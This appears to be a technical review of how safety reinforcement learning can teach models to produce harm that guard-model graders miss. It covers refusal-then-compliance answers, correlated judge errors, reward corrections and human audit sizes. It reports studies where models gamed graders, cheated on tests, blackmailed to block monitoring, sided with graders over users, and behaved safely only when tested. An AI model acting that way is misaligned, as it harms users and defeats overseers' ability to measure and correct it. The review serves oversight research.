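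Health prompts made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so they contributed about 0.5 points to the overall rise of 1.5 in the first run. The other prompts contributed about 1.0, so most of the additional missed harm came from subjects where the increase was too small to be significant.

The evidence for this finding is also weak. The researchers looked for it only after seeing the results, the early window contained fewer than 60 harmful health prompts per run, and gpt-oss's judgments showed no significant change on them. A real effect is still plausible, because an answer about doses or symptoms can read like ordinary medical advice. The harm would then be hard for a judge to detect, and the model would not need to change much for the judge to miss it.

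The experiment grouped all other content as "everything else", so it can't show whether sexual, violent or private-data content would concentrate or escape. Guard models differ widely in how much of each they miss, so the average over all subjects could hide a category that behaves quite differently.

### Refusals that go on to comply

The reference judges' results differed most when WildGuard was the reward. According to Qwen3Guard, harmful answers fell from about 9% to under 1%, and passed harm stayed at around 0.2%. According to gpt-oss, passed harm rose significantly in the first run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and also rose in the second run, but not significantly.

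Most of the answers behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such late answers unsafe. Guard models may rely heavily on the opening of an answer, because answers that open with a refusal are nearly always harmless in their training data. This could easily be true of both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

On harmful prompts, the reward scored only safety, so it gave the model no reason to prefer these answers to plain refusals. It also gave the model no strong reason to avoid these answers. The pattern may have arisen because a penalty for drifting from the original model favors small changes, and adding a refusal to the front of an answer is a smaller change than dropping the content.

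The model did not become more harmful overall, even by gpt-oss's figures, which imply that the share of harmful answers fell from about 10% to 3% in the first run. But by the end, WildGuard confidently passed two thirds of the harmful answers, up from a tenth.

The benchmark results don't show which reference judge was right. On HarmBench, the model carried out only 4.0% and 6.3% of harmful requests after training. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests with its own grader, it scored 0.046 and 0.031, worse than the original model's 0.018, though all three scores are low. Having people read the 310 answers could help resolve the question, but the human audit did not include any WildGuard runs.

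### What the helpfulness score changed

Jev's probability reward made the models much safer but less useful. On harmless prompts, the reward only penalized refusals, so a short answer received the same reward as a thorough one. Llama's average answer to general instructions fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

To counter this, Lee and colleagues had Jev rate answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. The reward on those prompts became

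$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is the expected rating and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is the probability that the answer is a refusal. Harmful prompts kept the safety-only reward. A missed harmful answer therefore earned nothing extra for being detailed, unlike under the Qwen Team's hybrid reward.

The table gives the final results of two runs for each setup. The win rate is how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Over-refusal is the share of prompts the model refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

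| Model and reward | Harmful requests carried out | Win rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama, plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Qwen, plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

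The helpfulness score restored most of the lost quality, and on Llama the trained model beat the original. It didn't reduce safety in three of the four runs. The rate of harmful answers that the classifier passed also fell in all four, to between 0.03% and 0.47%. Longer answers can't explain why the trained Llama beat the original, because its answers were still about 30% shorter than before training. However, no person checked gpt-oss's preferences.

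Over-refusal remained a serious problem. One Qwen run ended up refusing 70% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, about four times the original rate, and the other refused 27%.

Comparing rewards at a single checkpoint is unreliable because the share of harmful requests carried out can change sharply within 100 steps. In one of Llama's probability runs, it rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. In a run with gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, it fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200. The researchers could not explain the largest drop.

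### Evidence from other training runs

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind encountered an early version of the problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They made a language model less toxic by filtering its training data, screening its outputs and steering it as it generated text. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier built for online comments, and had people rate samples from each version.

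People agreed that the model had become less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic were false alarms, many of them about identity. In one version trained on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

This can happen even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of texts are toxic, 92% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are toxic, 31% of its flags are correct. These errors were false alarms rather than misses, and the researchers used no reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies. As training removes the harm that a classifier recognizes, false alarms make up more of its flags, and misses make up more of the remaining harm.

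Later studies of safety training have rarely measured missed harm separately. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both an attacker that writes deceptive prompts and a defender that answers them. The WildGuard classifier judged the exchanges. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 86.4% of the time before training and 48.9% afterwards.

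Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their models did not merely learn to score well with WildGuard. Replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard as the reward improved eight of eleven safety scores, even though WildGuard was still used for some of the scoring. The trained models also resisted automated attacks better according to two unrelated judges, one of them GPT-4o. Finally, they improved on benchmarks that come with their own labels.

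This is good evidence that total harm fell, but it doesn't rule out escape. Llama's yes/no runs also improved on a benchmark with a different grader while missed harm grew. Checking with a second guard model is a weak test too, because guard models tend to miss the same harmful answers. Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed in Lee and colleagues' offline test, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three.

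The game also gives the attacker no reason to look for harm that the classifier misses, and more training can't fix this. The attacker earns points when the classifier flags the defender's answer as harmful, so an attack counts as a failure if the classifier misses the harm it produces. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every attack if the game reaches equilibrium, but "safe" here means that the reward model scores the answer at zero or higher.

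The defender's reward discourages open compliance. On a harmful prompt, the defender gets one bonus if its answer is labeled harmless and another if it is labeled a refusal, so harmful instructions that the classifier misses earn less than a refusal. But an answer that refuses and then complies could earn both bonuses.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, plain GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 32.6%, but raised it on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%. The researchers didn't check whether their reward model had approved such answers during training, so the model may have learned to produce harm that the reward model misses, or the rise may have another cause. The rise did not occur with the larger Qwen3-8B. The researchers' own method, which also trains the model on written examples of safe answers, brought both of Qwen3-4B's rates below 4%.

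Models may rarely learn to produce the harm that a classifier misses, partly because a model can't learn from answers it never writes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that GRPO reinforces only behavior that a model already produces consistently, so its existing safety habits limit what it can discover. If one answer in 1,000 exploited a blind spot, a group of eight answers would contain at least one about 0.8% of the time. In a run like Lee and colleagues', that would be around 30 of the 3,800 groups for harmful prompts. A method that picked the best of 160 candidates would have at least one such answer to choose from about 15% of the time.

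Exploitation was clearer in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with language models judging the answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. The models fooled the more accurate judges less. Correct rewards didn't detectably help the smaller model either, so part of the failure was that it couldn't learn the task, whereas chat models can already refuse.

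### Could rewarded misbehavior spread?

Rewarding a harmful answer that the classifier misses might also teach the model to misbehave in other situations. Researchers have seen this happen in experiments on cheating, mostly in coding tasks. None of these experiments tested what happens when a moderation classifier misses harmful content.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, for instance by blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

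When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. This suggests that the spread of misbehavior depends on the model associating the rewarded act with wrongdoing.

Learning to cheat does not reliably lead to wider misbehavior across models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study that had found this effect. Their open models learned to cheat in most settings, but wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b barely changed when it learned to cheat from hints in the prompt.

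Jose and Stastny's experiment also involved much more bad behavior than safety training does. Their models ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' runs, confident misses never exceeded 4% of answers to harmful prompts, and training rewarded far more refusals. A model might also not treat borderline medical advice as wrongdoing. These differences make a similar spread of bad behavior less likely in safety training, but only an experiment could rule it out.

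Models may also learn to act on what they believe the grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, a version of an OpenAI model from late in training had to give a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

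To measure whether a model sides with graders over the people it is meant to serve, the researchers trained two copies of it on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it was taught graders reward, the model is siding with the graders.

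The researchers applied the test to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded also had much more effect on a late version's honesty than on an early version's, as measured by whether it broke a promise to finish a task.

A model might learn to predict accurately which harmful answers a moderation classifier misses. It could then produce them directly, without first having to sample them by chance. It might also behave well whenever it suspected it was being evaluated, which would make the harm that the classifier misses harder to measure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in controlled experiments learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, sometimes with no drop in their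 usual scores. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the safety experiments may not be capable of much of this, so their results could understate the risk for larger models.

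## Checks before, during and after training

Testing a grader before training costs very little. When Jev changed version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 labeled items for 14 cents. But tests on fixed answers can't show what a policy model will learn to write, and a second AI judge often misses the same harm as the first. People have to read the trained model's answers to find harm that every judge missed. To rule out that 1% of the answers a grader passes are harmful, they would have to read about 300 of those answers and find no harm in any of them.

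### A four-stage protocol

Lee and colleagues propose four checks for any judge that gives a probability of harm. They fixed only one criterion in advance, the rule for choosing the confidence threshold. The other criteria are recommendations based on their own training runs, and nobody has yet tested them on new runs.

| Stage | What the developer does | Can reveal | Can miss | Cost in the study |
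|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | fixes the judge's question and confidence threshold | a judge that is often wrong when confident | rare kinds of harm | 100 labeled answers |
| Offline test | runs the judge on human-labeled answers | which type of error dominates | errors on answers unlike the test set | $0.14 in judge calls |
| Trial training | trains a model and tracks missed harm | growth in missed harm | harm that the reference judges also miss | $1.60–2.20 in judge calls and six GPU hours per run |
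| Human audit | has two people label answers from the end of training | harm that every judge missed | rare harm, and changes during training | 200 answers, each read twice |

Models like Jev may choose an answer based on the name of an option rather than its definition, so Lee and colleagues defined "true" and "false" to match their ordinary meanings.

A reward passes trial training if the passed-harm rate (the share of answers to harmful prompts that are confident misses) falls significantly. If the rate rises significantly, the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. Inconclusive runs go to the human audit, as do runs that show a significant rise under a second reference judge.

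By these rules, Jev's probability reward passed in seven of its 11 runs, and its yes/no reward failed in both of its runs. The setup and the offline test could not have predicted this difference, because they evaluate the judge, which was the same for both rewards.

The audit is an imperfect backup for an inconclusive run, because it covers only the end of training and can't show whether missed harm grew.

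### When the grader changes version

After a version update, the protocol requires repeating the offline test, checking that the old threshold still meets the accuracy rule, and repeating trial training with the new version. A different judge has to go through all four stages.

The new version of Jev agreed with the old one on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. Its confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate at the old threshold of 0.93, so Lee and colleagues kept it. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration answers.

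Agreement this high still allows roughly 30 to 80 changed verdicts among the 4,324 items. If many of them concerned one kind of harm, the judge could get worse at detecting it while the total number of misses stayed the same. Comparing the versions category by category would reveal this without extra judge calls.

### Why a second judge catches less than expected

A second judge helps most when its errors are independent of the first judge's. In Lee and colleagues' offline test, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of 267 harmful answers, or 10.9%. If its errors had nothing to do with Jev's, it would also have missed about 10.9% of the 30 answers that Jev confidently missed:

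$$30 \times \frac{29}{267} \approx 3.3$$

Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the harmful answers that got past Jev and 14 (5.9%) of the other 237. A harmful answer was therefore more than eight times as likely to get past Llama Guard 3 if it had got past Jev. Requiring both judges to pass an answer confidently would remove half of Jev's confident misses, compared with about nine tenths if the two judges' errors were independent. Using WildGuard as the second judge would do no better.

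A second judge that sees only the answers the classifier is unsure about can't catch the classifier's confident misses. To find out whether a second judge would catch them if it saw them, Lee and colleagues gave the 200 answers from their human audit to several general models. The table uses the audit's final labels.

| Second judge | Confident misses caught | Uncertain cases: harmful answers caught | Uncertain cases: false alarms |
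|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 18 of 31 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 1 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 31 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also caught only one. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, and some may not have been real misses, given how little the annotators agreed. A judge that caught a quarter of such answers would miss all ten about 6% of the time.

Both models did much better on the uncertain cases, but gpt-4o-mini raised more than two false alarms for every harmful answer it caught. These false alarms may have affected training. When Llama's reward used gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases, the trained models refused 49.7% and 39.3% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% when it used Jev alone, and safety did not clearly improve. Lee and colleagues recommend using general language models to monitor training but not in the reward. A stronger second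 judge might change that advice, since gpt-5.6-sol raised fewer than half as many false alarms as gpt-4o-mini.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they all make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they provide as much information as this number of independent judges:

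$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models provided 2.18 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1 / 0.391).

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

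Kohli's main task was to decide how two sentences were logically related, which is very different from content moderation. Kohli also deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

On safety data, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence between judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human safety preferences. The three judges were equivalent to 1.37 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

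Judges from different companies still made correlated errors, but mixing stronger and weaker models helped. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones had the equivalent of 3.11 independent votes and was 71.3% accurate. These judges compared pairs of answers, so the results don't show how often they would all pass the same harmful answer. In the offline test, Jev's and Llama Guard 3's confident misses on harmful answers had a correlation of about 0.45, which makes the two equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the same formula.

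### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader makes each kind of error, a formula can remove the average effect on the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. Let $\tilde r$ be 1 for an answer that the grader labels safe and 0 for one it labels unsafe, and let $m$ be the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The corrected reward is

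$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - m}{1 - m - f}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, which is 0.7 when the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The reward for a "safe" label is then (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14, and the reward for an "unsafe" label is (0 − 0.2) / 0.7 = −0.29. A harmful answer gets the first reward 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time, for an average of 0. A safe answer averages 1, and both averages match the rewards a perfect grader would give.

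Standard GRPO cancels the correction, because rescaling and shifting all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the spread that error-free rewards would have had.

In one test by El Mansouri and colleagues, a small model solved 75.7% of school mathematics problems after training with random errors artificially added to its rewards. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting their spread as well gave 77.9%, close to the 78.4% with perfect rewards. They also tried a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With real reward models as graders, the correction then raised mathematics scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points.

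The main cost is the labels needed to estimate the error rates. To estimate $J$ within a relative error of $\delta$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of being further off, El Mansouri and colleagues show that it is enough to have this many labeled examples of each kind:

$$n \geq \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

If $J$ is 0.7, estimating it to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 harmful and 1,800 harmless answers. The formula is conservative, so fewer would often be enough. In safety training, people have to label these answers, whereas in mathematics an answer key can supply the labels.

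The correction also assumes that errors are random. Suppose the grader in the example passes every harmful answer that carries a medical disclaimer. Each of these answers earns 1.14 after the correction, while safe answers average 1. Before the correction, the harmful answers earned 1 and safe answers averaged 0.90, so the correction widens the harmful answers' advantage from 0.10 to 0.14. It can't remove that advantage because it rescales the rewards without changing which answers score higher.

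Cai and colleagues acknowledge that bias remains when errors depend on features that the model can change, such as style. They tested the correction with error rates that varied with an answer's format, and it raised the average mathematics score from 17.6% to 31.2%. But only the rate of wrongly rejected answers varied, while the rate of wrongly accepted ones, the equivalent of misses, stayed at 20%. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

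### Monitoring during training

Watching the reward during training can't reveal harmful answers that the grader misses, because those answers raise the reward. A developer needs other evaluators, preferably of a different type from the grader. In Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs, the general model gpt-oss detected a rise in missed harm that the guard model Qwen3Guard did not, though using two evaluators still can't reveal harm that both miss.

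Developers should also evaluate several checkpoints, since safety can change sharply within 100 steps, as it did in some of these runs. If they choose the checkpoint with the best benchmark score, part of that score may be luck, so a separate test set gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

A developer could also use trusted verdicts as the reward in some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the models kept producing whatever triggered the faulty checker's errors.

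A careful person is the closest thing to a perfect checker in safety training. In a run like Lee and colleagues', people would have to judge 7,680 answers to stand in for the grader once every 10 steps, or 38,400 to do so once every 2 steps.

### Measuring errors again after training

A classifier's error rates measured before training may be wrong for the trained model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is barely better than chance. When Fiedler applied the judge's error rates for one model's answers to both models, one comparison favored the less accurate model with high confidence. Training can also change a model's answers, so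 comparing the same model before and after training carries a similar risk.

This matters for a standard correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for scores from AI judges. In terms of harm, if a judge flags a share $p$ of answers, the estimated share that is really harmful is

$$\hat h = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 3% of a trained model's answers. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimated true rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or 1.1%. If training has raised the miss rate to 60%, the correct estimate is 0.01 / 0.38, or 2.6%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so only fresh human labels on the trained model's answers can show which estimate is right.

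### How many answers people need to read

Suppose people read $n$ randomly chosen answers that the grader passed. If 1% of all passed answers were harmful, the chance of finding no harmful ones would be $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so a clean audit of 299 answers rules out a share of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the audit allows for some harmful answers, it has to be larger:

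| Harmful answers allowed | Answers to read |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The developer should choose a row before starting. Planning to find zero harmful answers is risky even if the model is fairly safe. If 0.5% of the model's answers are harmful, an audit of 299 answers has a 78% chance of finding at least one.

Other questions require people to read far more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they would need to label about 2,300 answers from before training and another 2,300 from after it. To show that a grader misses less than 1% of harmful answers, they would need at least 299 harmful ones. If 3% of the model's answers are harmful, finding that many would require reading about 10,000.

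These figures assume that the answers are independent and the labels correct. Several answers to one prompt tend to be alike, so sampling one per prompt is better. If annotators wrongly call 2% of harmless answers harmful, they will report about six harmful answers in 299 even when there are none. If they recognize only 80% of harmful answers, finding none in 299 rules out a harmful share of 1.25% or more, rather than 1% or more. A second reader can reduce both problems but adds more reading.

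Auditors can save time by sampling suspicious answers more heavily and then weighting the results, but the groups they sample lightly can account for most of the uncertainty. For example, Lee and colleagues estimate 0.1% harm among answers passed by both Jev and Qwen3Guard. Refusals carry 94.5% of the weight in that estimate, but the audit included only 15 of them. Finding no harm in 15 answers only rules out a harmful share above about 18%. Plain refusals are almost certainly harmless, but some models in the study learned to open with a refusal and then comply, so a larger sample would be worthwhile, and most refusals are quick to read.

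Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy model's own answers at the start and end of training, and breaking the results down by category. They also recommend testing how well a grader resists deliberate manipulation.

Checking each category separately multiplies the number of answers that reviewers have to read. To show that at most 1% of the passed answers are harmful in each of three categories (sexual, violent and private-data content), they need to read about 900 answers, even if none is harmful. Without a breakdown by category, an audit can easily overlook a serious problem. Suppose 5% of the passed answers concern private data and a tenth of those are harmful. They add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall share of missed harm, and a random sample of 299 answers would include about 15 on private data, of which one or two would be harmful.
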